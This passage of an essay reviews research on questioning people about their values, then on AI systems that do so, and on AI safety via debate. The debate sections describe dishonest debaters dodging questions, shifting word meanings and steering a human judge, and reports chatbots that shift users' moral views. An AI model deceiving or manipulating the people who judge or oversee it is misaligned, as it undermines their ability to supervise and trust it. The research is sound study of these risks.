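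Later work found that the effect is real but narrower and much smaller than it first seemed. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the laboratory data because the original tests treated each conflict as independent, although many came from the same person. After the correction, people favoured the standard rule over its reverse for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The paper also reports a new online experiment on the independence rule with 451 Americans. Participants who had endorsed the rule and broken it corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, against 7 per cent for the reversed rule. In the laboratory, the figure for the independence rule had been about 71 per cent. Of the new participants, 51 per cent endorsed the reversed rule, which suggests that many agreed to rules they had not understood,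 much as Euthyphro did with Socrates' principles of definition.

The independence rule, which Savage defended, has fared worst. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people went on breaking it after reading arguments for it, and Humphrey and Kruse confirmed this in 2024. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people reject the rule, but also that it may be too complicated for them to see when they have broken it. The violations are evidence about people's values only if the first explanation is right. The method of confrontation may also matter. Nielsen and Rehbeck explain the rules in the abstract and ask people to endorse them before showing them a conflict, whereas Humphrey and Kruse confront people directly. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both approaches as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching".

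All of this evidence comes from gambles for at most 30 dollars. People may give up a choice between lotteries far more easily than a conviction about how to live.

### Defending an answer one never gave

A questioner who finds a contradiction usually begins by reminding the answerer of his earlier statements. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people notice when such a reminder is false. They asked 160 people walking in a park to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

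The questionnaire used a trick from stage magic. When participants folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck there and came off the page, revealing the opposite statements underneath. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now seemed to have strongly agreed that they should be permitted to.

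The experimenters asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed. Participants corrected slightly under half of the reversals, usually by saying that they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. These participants did have opinions, since the average undetected reversal moved an answer 4.4 points along the scale.

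This casts doubt on the assumption that the answerer has stable beliefs for a questioner to examine. People noticed reversals more often when they had felt strongly about a statement, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals of their most extreme answers. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing than anyone else.

Participants may have missed the reversal only because they trusted a written record more than their memory. It is reasonable to trust a form one has just filled in, and the experimenter also read the reversed answer back to them ("so you do agree that...?") before they explained it. This explains less well why they argued so fluently for the reversed answer, because someone with a settled conviction ought to feel uneasy when arguing against it.

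Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, secretly reversed people's answers to political statements in Argentina, both face to face and online. Participants were less confident in the reversed answers even when they had not noticed the change. The reversals also did not change how they intended to vote, although an earlier Swedish experiment had found such an effect. Part of the original opinion seems to have survived. Hall's team had found no loss of confidence when they secretly swapped jams and teas, so political opinions may leave more of a trace than tastes do.

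There is also little evidence that these reversals last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, mention studies in which people came to like the swapped option better, but this change appeared within seconds of the swap. Hall and colleagues think their participants might have kept the new opinions, but they could not test this because they explained the trick straight afterwards.

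Socrates, too, restates what people have agreed to, as he did for Callicles. The Swedish results suggest that many answerers would accept a distorted summary and then defend it. The sincerity rule wouldn't protect them, since by then they would believe what they were saying. The Argentine results suggest that asking people how confident they are, as well as whether they agree, would partly guard against this.

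### When the reasons fail and the judgment stays

In an unpublished study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 students at the University of Virginia about stories designed to provoke a strong reaction. In the best-known one, an adult brother and sister have sex once, by mutual consent and with two kinds of contraception. They keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students said this was wrong. The interviewer then rebutted their reasons one by one, pointing to the contraception when a student mentioned birth defects and replying that the story ruled out emotional damage when a student raised it.

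The share of students who thought the act acceptable rose only from 20 to 32 per cent. Many of the rest ended up saying that they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why, which the researchers called *moral dumbfounding*. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* explains that the researchers had expected this for incest and cannibalism, but not for a dilemma about stealing to save a loved one's life, where they expected students to weigh the arguments. Haidt concluded that many moral judgments come from a flash of feeling, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

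The dumbfounded students resemble Laches, who is sure he knows what courage is though he can't say. Socrates hopes that people who can't explain their opinion will hold it less firmly, but most of these students did not. Their response may have been reasonable, because someone who is surer that an act is wrong than of any particular explanation should keep the judgment when the explanation fails. In that respect the study supports the idea that people keep their deeper beliefs when their beliefs conflict, though here the belief they kept was the one under attack.

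In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) dispute that the students had run out of reasons. They first asked 24 undergraduates to rate the story's believability from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer scored about 25, and the claim that no one would face bad consequences scored 20. Readers who doubt that the act was harmless have an obvious reason to condemn it.

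They then repeated the interview with 28 students, who could pick reasons from a printed list or add their own. Twenty-one disapproved of the siblings' act, and none of those who heard the interviewer's counterargument changed their minds. The average number of listed reasons they gave fell from about two to 0.28, and 15 chose the option for having no strong reason but feeling that the act was wrong. By the original standard, these 15 were dumbfounded. Yet when the researchers asked what the students actually believed, all 21 still expected bad consequences.

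When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency to the 17 students who had disowned their reasons while still expecting harm, all admitted they should not have dropped those reasons. Some couldn't explain why they had, but most said they had felt under pressure or thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur. The interview had hardly changed their beliefs, though it had changed what they were willing to say.

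Callicles says much the same about Polus but relied only on his own impression, whereas Royzman and his co-authors asked their students again after the argument. In a further study of 53 students, their estimate of the rate of dumbfounding fell to about zero once they took account of people who doubted that the act was harmless or who thought that breaking a moral norm could be wrong without harm.

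Other researchers think this correction goes too far. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (*Just wrong?*, 2023) report that the criteria Royzman's team used to exclude people had a false exclusion rate of 50 per cent. Their own stricter test had a rate of less than 10 per cent, and some dumbfounding remained under it. They also looked for dumbfounding outside the West, counting only participants who chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Half of 42 Chinese students gave that answer to at least one of four stories, as did 49 per cent of 181 Indian participants. Neither group's average judgment of any story shifted significantly after the counterarguments. A third sample of 253 people, mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, read milder stories in place of those about incest and cannibalism, and between 9 and 19 per cent gave the dumbfounded answer to each.

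McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn by habit to class some acts as wrong, especially taboo acts that nobody discusses, and so never practise giving reasons. This is plausible for incest, but it fits less well with the story that dumbfounded the largest number of Indian participants, in which someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. The man's death is a good reason to object, so at least some of the 26 per cent who said they couldn't think of a reason probably meant that they couldn't answer the last counterargument.

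People also need spare attention to come up with an answer. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes on the debate, quotes a 2008 report by Haidt and Björklund that a distracting mental task made people more dumbfounded but did not change their judgments or make them easier to persuade. Polus' silence under questioning is therefore poor evidence that he had nothing to say.

### Whether the change lasts

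Most of these experiments were over within an hour or so, but Milton Rokeach, a social psychologist at Michigan State University, studied long-range changes in values, attitudes and behaviour. He described this programme of research in a 1971 article in *American Psychologist*. Rokeach tried to make people aware of inconsistencies that he believed they already had, which is close to what Socrates says he does. Other psychologists created inner conflict by getting people to act against their values, or by telling them that people who mattered to them disagreed.

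Rokeach asked students to rank 18 values, including freedom and equality, by importance. He then showed them that other students had ranked freedom well above equality, and said he thought this meant such students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. He followed the students' values and behaviour over the next months. Those who received this message were more likely than a control group to change where they ranked freedom and equality.

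Rokeach thought that people change when something they learn about their own conduct makes them dissatisfied with themselves, and that inconsistency alone is not enough. This dissatisfaction is closer to the shame that Plato's visitor describes in the *Sophist* than to a wish for logical order. That wish could not explain the change, because ranking freedom above equality is not a contradiction. A student might do it because she wants everyone to be free, or because she thinks free people will demand equal treatment. Rokeach supplied the interpretation that made the ranking look selfish. An experimenter with other politics could have told students who put equality first that they were happy to let the state run other people's lives.

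The message therefore mixed the student's own testimony with other material. McLellan's *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, an experiment with 300 students, treated a student's own rankings, their peers' rankings and the experimenter's interpretation as separate kinds of information. Only the first comes from the student, so someone who moves equality up the list after hearing all three may have discovered a conflict, or may be going along with classmates or a professor.

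Self-confrontation might change people's values only in some directions. Grube (1976), in *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*, set out to test the hypothesis that self-confrontation can change values only in ways that maintain or raise a person's self-esteem. Even if the hypothesis is right, the limit is loose, because what raises a student's self-esteem depends partly on what the people around them admire.

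The best evidence of lasting change comes from a field experiment on dieting, *Value self confrontation as a method to aid in weight loss*. A preliminary study had found that people who succeeded in losing weight valued wisdom more than happiness, unlike those who failed. The researchers then randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to undergo a confrontation adapted from Rokeach's method, take part in a group discussion or receive no treatment. The confronted group lost more weight than the others over two months and kept it off for another year. Changes in how they ranked their values suggest that the method worked by making wisdom matter more to them relative to happiness.

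Not every attempt has succeeded. *Genetically Modified Foods, Personal Values, Perceptions of Morality*, a dissertation that tested self-confrontation with a different inventory of values, found that one group changed in how much it valued power and in its concern for the welfare of others. The group's other values and overall outlook did not change. If values form a connected system, a real change in one should affect related values, so these isolated shifts may have been due to chance.

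The dieters probably wanted to lose weight before anyone asked them about wisdom, and they could check the result on a scale. Rokeach's students had no such way to check whether equality deserved a higher place on their lists. A new ranking that lasted for months could mean that they had found out what they cared about or had learned what Rokeach thought they should care about.

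## AI systems that question people about their values

Rokeach's students all received much the same message about freedom and equality. An AI system could instead question each student separately, without an audience, starting from what that student had said. Richter (2026) points out in *Limitations of Computational Morality* that people already turn to chatbots for moral guidance, mostly without telling anyone. Several philosophers would like such a system to question people, as Socrates did, rather than advise them.

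### The Socratic assistant

The best-known proposal is Lara and Deckers's *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2019). They contrast their assistant with an AI adviser, which would ask you to rank a list of values and then recommend what to do in each case according to your ranking. Lara and Deckers think this adviser leaves you too little to do, even though it seems to respect your autonomy by working from your own values. Once you have ranked the values, you only accept or reject recommendations. You needn't understand how they follow from your values, so if the machine broke down you might decide no better than before. The adviser also gives you no reason to reconsider your ranking.

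Their assistant would start without any list. The user proposes an answer to a moral problem, the assistant questions it, and the user decides what to think. It would check six things:

| What the assistant checks | A question it might ask |
|---|---|
| Facts | Do you know that your claim has no scientific basis? |
| Concepts | What do you mean by this word? |
| Logic | Do you see that these two claims contradict each other? |
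| Ethical plausibility | Do you know that few people share this value? |
| The user's condition | Are you too tired or hungry to decide this now? |
| Carrying out the decision | Would this be a good way to do what you have decided? |

The check on logic is the closest to an elenchus. Suppose a user defends one action because it makes everybody happier, and demands another out of respect for a person, regardless of its effect on happiness. The assistant would ask for a higher principle that reconciles the two reasons. The conflict comes from the user's own answers, as in Plato's dialogues. But some people think happiness and respect are separate values with no principle above them, and this assistant would treat their view as a mistake to correct.

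The check on facts goes beyond Socrates' method, because he argues from premises the answerer accepts, while the assistant would bring in outside information. This is probably an improvement, since someone who is wrong about an action's effects can't tell which of their values it serves.

Lara (2021) develops the idea under the name SocrAI in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*. Lara argues that autonomy requires people to reflect on the values they act on, make them their own, and have the resolve to follow them. Questioning should exercise both reflection and resolve, while advice can change what people do without exercising either. Lara admits that refutation will confuse and discourage some users, and that only people who want an examined life will put up with it. Lara suggests that users may mind it less if the assistant resembles the Socrates of Plato's *Theaetetus*, who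 compares himself to a midwife delivering other people's ideas, than if it confronts them as Socrates does in the early dialogues.

SocrAI is supposed to be neutral about values, but it can still steer users through its questions. Lara sees no problem if SocrAI learns that users become most precise when it lets an inaccuracy pass and follows the argument to its end. Socrates did something similar when Polus, repeating Socrates' definition of "fine", changed "benefit" to "good". Socrates let the change pass and then used it against him. Lara and Deckers also expect people to trust the assistant more than they trust human partners, and they see this as an advantage because its arguments will be harder to resist. But to the extent that users are persuaded by their trust in the machine, they aren't reasoning for themselves.

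### Several voices, and questions that give orders

In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) object that a neutral questioner isn't very Socratic, since Socrates had a point of view and people learned from arguing with it. They propose several "AI mentors", each trained in a different tradition. Virtual versions of Socrates, Confucius and the Stoic Epictetus would argue with one another and with the user, who would remain in charge. They compare this to science, where researchers favour their own hypotheses and rely on rivals to expose their biases.

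Rival questioners would make steering easier to detect. A conviction that survives questions from a Stoic mentor and a Confucian one is more likely to be the user's own than one that has faced only a single line of argument, as Polus's thesis did. The protection is weaker if all the mentors run on the same language model, because they may then share its blind spots. Volkman and Gabriels accept that such conversations may end in aporia and make moral thinking harder, which they consider a philosopher's proper job. They say that testing is needed to find out whether the mentors would improve anyone's thinking.

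Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, prefer machines that inspire people over machines that act as authorities. An authority machine tells you to order the vegan pizza, and you rely on its word, whereas an inspiration machine asks why you might choose it over the steak. If you work out the reasons, you can apply them to other meals. Landes and colleagues think the Socratic assistant is the most promising design for an inspiration machine.

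They also see that a question doesn't always make people think. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is in effect an instruction to order the pizza. A statement can also make people think, if they treat it as something to accept or reject. Several questions on Lara and Deckers' list push people toward an answer. Hearing that few people share your value may prompt you to reconsider it, but it may also embarrass you into dropping it, as Callicles thought had happened to Polus.

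### A working system

Allen (2026), in *Elenchus*, describes a program of that name in which a language model questions a person and keeps a written record of the answers. The person's position has two parts, the claims he accepts (commitments) and the claims he rejects (denials). The exchange runs as follows:

1. The answerer adds a commitment or a denial.
2. The model looks for a *tension*, a group of commitments and denials that it thinks nobody can reasonably hold together.
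3. The answerer retracts one of the claims, refines one to remove the conflict, or contests the tension by denying that there is any conflict.
4. If he retracts or refines, the program records that he accepts the incompatibility. If he contests, it drops the tension.

Someone might hold that lying is always wrong but deny that he was wrong to praise his host's dinner. If the praise was a lie, the model could flag a possible tension between these two positions. The model can also generate questions about a claim it classifies as vague, even when it detects no tension.

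The program stores each commitment, denial, tension and question as a separate labelled entry on GitHub, a website where programmers keep code and track problems. The answerer can read the whole record at any time, and the next session starts from it. A tension stays open until he deals with it. Unlike Polus, he doesn't have to find the faulty step on the spot, and can come back to the tension the following week.

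In Allen's program, the model proposes tensions and is instructed to ask rather than assert. An accepted tension means only that certain claims don't fit together, not that any particular one is false. The answerer alone decides what to withdraw. The program therefore stops where Benson thinks Socrates stops, whereas Vlastos thinks Socrates goes on to declare the thesis false.

The program can also steer the answerer, because the model selects which tensions to raise. Allen worries more about missed tensions than about false alarms, since the answerer can contest a false alarm but may never learn of a conflict that nobody mentions. The model can also steer him if it words his commitments. In Hall and colleagues' park experiment, many people defended a reversed answer when they saw it on their own form, so a written record protects the answerer only if he checks each entry when the model writes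 it.

Allen tested the program on PROV-O, a technical vocabulary for recording where data came from, rather than on values. An expert who had helped edit the family of specifications that includes PROV-O answered the questions. The model extracted ten commitments from a 350-word passage and raised seven challenges. By the end, the expert had 19 commitments and no unresolved tensions. The expert had also retracted one claim after remembering that another document had extended the relevant part of the standard. Six of the seven challenges matched problems that the standard's designers had documented.

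This is good evidence that a language model can find the weak points in a position. It is weaker evidence that a model can discover new ones, because the expert already knew the problems, and Allen leaves that test to future work. Values would be harder to test, since researchers would have no documented list of the conflicts in an ordinary person's values to compare with the model's questions.

*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents another such system, a tutor that discusses faulty reasoning from US presidential debates with people who think the reasoning is sound. If a learner offers no evidence, the tutor asks for some. If the learner has evidence but hasn't connected it to the claim, the tutor asks about the missing assumption. It refutes only arguments that are complete but still flawed. Twenty people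 who tried the tutor rated it above ordinary language models, but their ratings don't measure whether they got better at spotting fallacies.

Shi and colleagues count it as a failure when a tutor gives up its position under pressure. That makes sense for fallacies, where the tutor knows the argument is bad. A system that questions people about their values has no known right answer to defend, so it should be able to change course when the user makes a good point.

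### Models that argue from a principle

Most experiments on AI influence use systems that argue or discuss. These experiments show how much a conversation can change people's views, but they can't show whether questioning would help people find out what they value.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One followed deontological principles, under which some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm. The other followed utilitarian principles, which judge acts by their effect on overall well-being. In the first week, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed every dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, before judging it again. Two weeks after that, participants judged the dilemmas alone again.

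Ten of the dilemmas involve a harmful act that would do more good than harm, so it is right under one principle and wrong under the other. The other ten involve similar acts with smaller benefits, which are wrong under both. The researchers used the answers to give each person two separate scores, so one can rise without the other falling. In the standard calculation, the utilitarian score *U* is the share of acts a person rejects in the second set minus the share rejected in the first. The deontological score *D* is the share rejected in the first set divided by 1 − *U*. Someone who rejects nine acts in the second set and five in the first has a *U* of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a *D* of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83.

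That is what happened. The deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores and left their utilitarian scores about the same, and the utilitarian chatbot did the reverse. The differences between the two groups, in standard deviations, were large and shrank over the next two weeks:

| Score | Straight after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 0.90 | 0.53 |
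| Utilitarian | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The later decline was statistically clear only in the group that had talked to the deontological chatbot, and its members still scored well above where they had started.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments. The final test gives this some support, because people answered without the chatbot. But it used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered their earlier verdicts. Many people care about both rules and results, and each chatbot may have strengthened a commitment that its users really had. But even if participants were convinced and every argument was reasonable, the researchers were steering them, because which commitment grew stronger depended on the chatbot they were randomly assigned.

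In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, a control group judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. People who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher than this group on the deontological scale and, this time, 0.75 lower on the utilitarian one. All the participants then rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as compulsory organ donation and government surveillance. The researchers estimate that the rise in deontological scores lowered agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect. These estimates cover only the effect through the deontological score, not the overall change in support for each policy.

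### Comparing AI conversations with citizens' deliberation

An AI that changes people's minds may influence them for better or worse, and researchers need a way to tell which. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. In such a poll, a representative group of citizens gives its opinions, reads balanced material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and then gives its opinions again. If conversations with an AI move people's opinions in the same directions as these polls do, that is some reason to think the AI's influence is healthy.

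The researchers asked 4,088 Americans for their views on some of 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. Three-quarters then discussed their topic with one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for about ten minutes on average. The others talked to a model about travel.

About 44 per cent of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move the way it had in the polls, while the travel group showed no such pattern. The six models had similar effects.

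The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank in the deliberative polls but stayed about the same after the AI conversations. Opinions became slightly more spread out after people talked to the models, though the difference from the travel group could be due to chance. The partisan gap may have remained because people talked privately with a chatbot rather than with fellow citizens who disagreed with them, as they do in a deliberative poll.

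Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because it doesn't require anyone to agree on which opinions are right. But it compares the opinions people end up with, and they acknowledge that a model might produce the same result through a different process. The comparison also uses averages. A person could change his opinion in the same direction as the citizens in a poll because a chatbot explained the tax system well, or because he deferred to it. To learn whether the new opinion fits his values better than the old one, a researcher would have to ask him about his values.

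### What changes a factual belief

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) varied conversations with an AI model to find out which ingredient changes people's minds. Earlier work had found that talking to an AI model substantially reduces belief in conspiracy theories. In two new experiments with 2,193 Americans, participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. They rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued against it, and rated their confidence again.

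The effect remained when the researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, when they presented the exchange as a debate, when they cut the model's replies to about half their length, and when they told the model to inform people instead of persuading them. A single message tailored to the person's reasons worked as well. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

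This supports one part of the Socratic assistant, its check on facts. It also suggests that, for beliefs of this kind, one relevant, well-argued message from an AI system is enough, without a long exchange of questions. Values are different, because evidence can show that a particular plot never happened but not how much someone should care about freedom compared with equality. A person who corrects a factual mistake may change his mind about a policy without changing his values.

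Costello and colleagues found that people changed their beliefs even when they knew the AI meant to persuade them. An AI that questions people about their values therefore needn't be less effective if it discloses its purpose, but disclosure alone may not protect people from an AI that is steering them.

### Consistency in the questioner

A system that tests people for consistency should presumably be consistent itself. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue well about moral dilemmas and then tested its judgment. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that no course of action could satisfy both duties in any of them. They had the model write eight answers to each prompt and compare them in pairs, then trained it on its own judgments of which answer was better argued.

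Training made the model more decisive. On difficult cases in a separate test, swapping the order of the options had changed its verdict 14.3 per cent of the time, and this fell to 6.6 per cent. Its judgment did not improve in the same way:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with whoever was telling the story, from both sides of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
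| Identified the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The experiment tested one small model and didn't measure influence on people, but it still gives a good reason not to choose an AI questioner for its consistency alone. Someone who asks whether he was right to break a promise may have left out what the promise meant to the other person. A model that accepts his account won't ask about that, even if it gives the same verdict in any order.

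## AI debaters questioning a human judge

When an AI system accepts one side of a story, a second system with a reason to disagree might ask about the other side. Partly for this reason, researchers have proposed AI debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do.

### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), an OpenAI paper, sets out rules for a debate between two AI agents. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each agent only for winning, so the proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

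"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because if both agents always choose their strongest point, one line of argument is evidence of how the others would have gone.

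Irving and colleagues make this precise with an analogy from the theory of computation. Let *H* be a judge who can check only simple things. The first debater wins if there is a statement *x* that makes *H* say yes whatever reply *y* the second debater gives. With another round, the condition becomes "there is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z* that makes *H* say yes", and so on. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, a judge limited to quick calculations (those that take polynomial time) can settle any problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe contains far more problems than the judge could solve alone. The proof assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, and no human judge meets that condition.

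In their one experiment, Irving and colleagues used a small neural network as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with random pixels, and 88.9 per cent when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them. They acknowledged that someone could accept such results and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions. They worried in particular that human judges might accept whatever fits what they already believe.

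For questions of value, debate needs a definition of the right answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) defines human values roughly as whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". It defines the right answer as the one a person would give with unlimited knowledge and time, and with help in avoiding biases, and identifies this with reflective equilibrium. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists*, a shorter page with the same title, adds that some of people's ethical beliefs are "inconsistent on reflection", as Socrates repeatedly found when he questioned people.

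This account assumes that the judge's values are good enough to build on. A judge who drops a bias once someone points it out should improve through debate, while one who likes having it confirmed should get worse. In a 2018 talk on the proposal, Askell suggested that debate may bring out the better side of people above some threshold of rationality and goodness, and the worse side of people below it. Brickhouse and Smith had the same worry about the elenchus.

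Askell also gave an example in which debate helps someone find out what she cares about. One agent recommends a red road bike, and the other a blue bike that costs $100 less. The first points out that the red bike is easier to ride on the local hills. If that matters more to the buyer than anything the second agent could truthfully mention, the second should concede. The buyer has then learned which reason decides the question for her. But the first agent guessed that she cared about hills, when it could have asked her.

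### Who questions whom

In published versions of debate, the debaters question each other or the judge questions them. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 in which human experts stood in for the two AI systems and argued about physics puzzles. The dishonest debater often avoided questions, asked new ones to gain time, and controlled how the judge saw the problem.

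Ambiguous words were especially hard to handle. In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills. If it includes the air, the total displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning avoided the latest objection. Vlastos found the same fault in Socrates' use of "painful" against Polus.

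Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made its claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the questioner will attack, so it can't adjust its answers to protect that part. The opponent must either commit to one meaning or contradict itself, and the questioner can quote the answers to the judge. This is close to an elenchus, but the answerer is another debater, and the human judge listens as Gorgias' audience did.

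In other versions, the judge asks the questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) mentions a 2023 study of this kind with human judges. Debaters don't question the judge in any of these protocols, so having them do so would extend the idea.

There are two good reasons to let debaters question the judge. Irving and colleagues note that a debate may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. A debater who could question the judge would find this out. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate about computer science in which a lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater never realised what the judge was thinking. The organisers let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate, but a question from the debater might have exposed the misunderstanding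 just as well.

The extension would also put the judge where Polus was, with some differences:

| | Plato's dialogues | Cross-examination between debaters | A debater questioning the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The interlocutor | A copy of the other debater | The human judge |
| Who picks the premises | Mostly Socrates | The debater who asks | The debater who asks |
| Who wants to win | Often both, though Socrates denies it | Both debaters | Both debaters |
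| Is a rival questioner present? | Rarely | Yes | Only if the rules provide one |
| Who decides the result | Nobody, officially | The judge | The judge, who has just been answering |

The last row of the table matters most, because the judge decides whether the debater wins. Socrates could embarrass the people he questioned because, at least until his trial, they had no prize to withhold from him. A debater that shows the judge that her values conflict may annoy her, so it would often be safer to collect admissions she is happy to make and then tell her that they support its side.

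### One judge, two verdicts

Suppose a city asks a resident to judge whether the police may run live face recognition on street cameras. She cares about both privacy and public safety and is undecided.

The first debater wants her to say "forbid". It asks whether the police should track people they have no reason to suspect, and she says no. It asks whether cameras that identify everyone who walks past would do that, and she says yes. The second debater wants "allow". It asks whether the police should use a tool that quickly finds kidnapped children, as long as it costs other people little. She says yes. It then asks whether this system is such a tool, and she says yes again, because being identified by a camera seems a small thing to put up with. She has now agreed to four claims:

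1. The police shouldn't track people they have no reason to suspect.
2. Live face recognition tracks everyone who walks past.
3. The police should use a tool that quickly finds kidnapped children, if it costs other people little.
4. Live face recognition is such a tool.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that the city should forbid the system, and claims 3 and 4 imply that it should allow it. She meant every answer, and neither debater made a mistake in logic. She might have concluded that she puts privacy first if she had met only the first debater, or the opposite if she had met only the second.

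After hearing both, she knows that she can't keep all four claims, but not which to give up, since a contradiction alone never settles that. She also hasn't learned how much privacy or safety matters to her, because nobody has asked her to trade some of one for some of the other.

Better questions would help. Claims 2 and 4 are partly factual, and each debater could correct what the other says about the system. If the system turns out to delete every face that doesn't match a missing child, she might withdraw claim 2 and accept the cameras, which would suggest that she objected to the police keeping records. If she still objects, she may dislike being identified at all. Someone could also ask whether she would allow the system if it found one child a month, or one every ten years. The point at which her answer changes would suggest how much weight she gives each value. A debater who wants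 to win will ask such questions only when it expects the answers to help its case.

### Debates with human judges

The best evidence that a rival debater helps comes from factual disputes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from AI systems. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either. In *consultancy*, the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct half the time.

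*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The five experiments with people produced 507 judgments.

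| Study and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026), debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026), consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026), debate with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate worked better than a single adviser, or consultant, in both studies. In Rahman and colleagues' study, when a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49 per cent of the final judgments were still right. When the judge was wrong and the consultant right, 75 per cent ended up right. The consultant was more persuasive when it was right, but it was still very persuasive when it was wrong. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 23 per cent of consultancy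 sessions but only 9 per cent of debates. Sceptics also became more accurate after debate, but they did so after consultancy too, and the difference could be due to chance.

The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent in Carro and colleagues' study is statistically significant, but judges had only two possible answers, so those who lost faith in their first answer and guessed would have been right about half the time. More than half the gain could therefore have come from people giving up a false belief, as Socrates hoped they would, without finding the true one. In the same study, debate gave mixed results when AI models were the judges, which matters if developers use such models in place of people.

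These experiments don't test debaters who question the judge. Carro and colleagues recorded the judges' prior beliefs but didn't tell the debaters, whereas a debater who questioned the judge would learn which of her beliefs it could use.

### When there is no answer key

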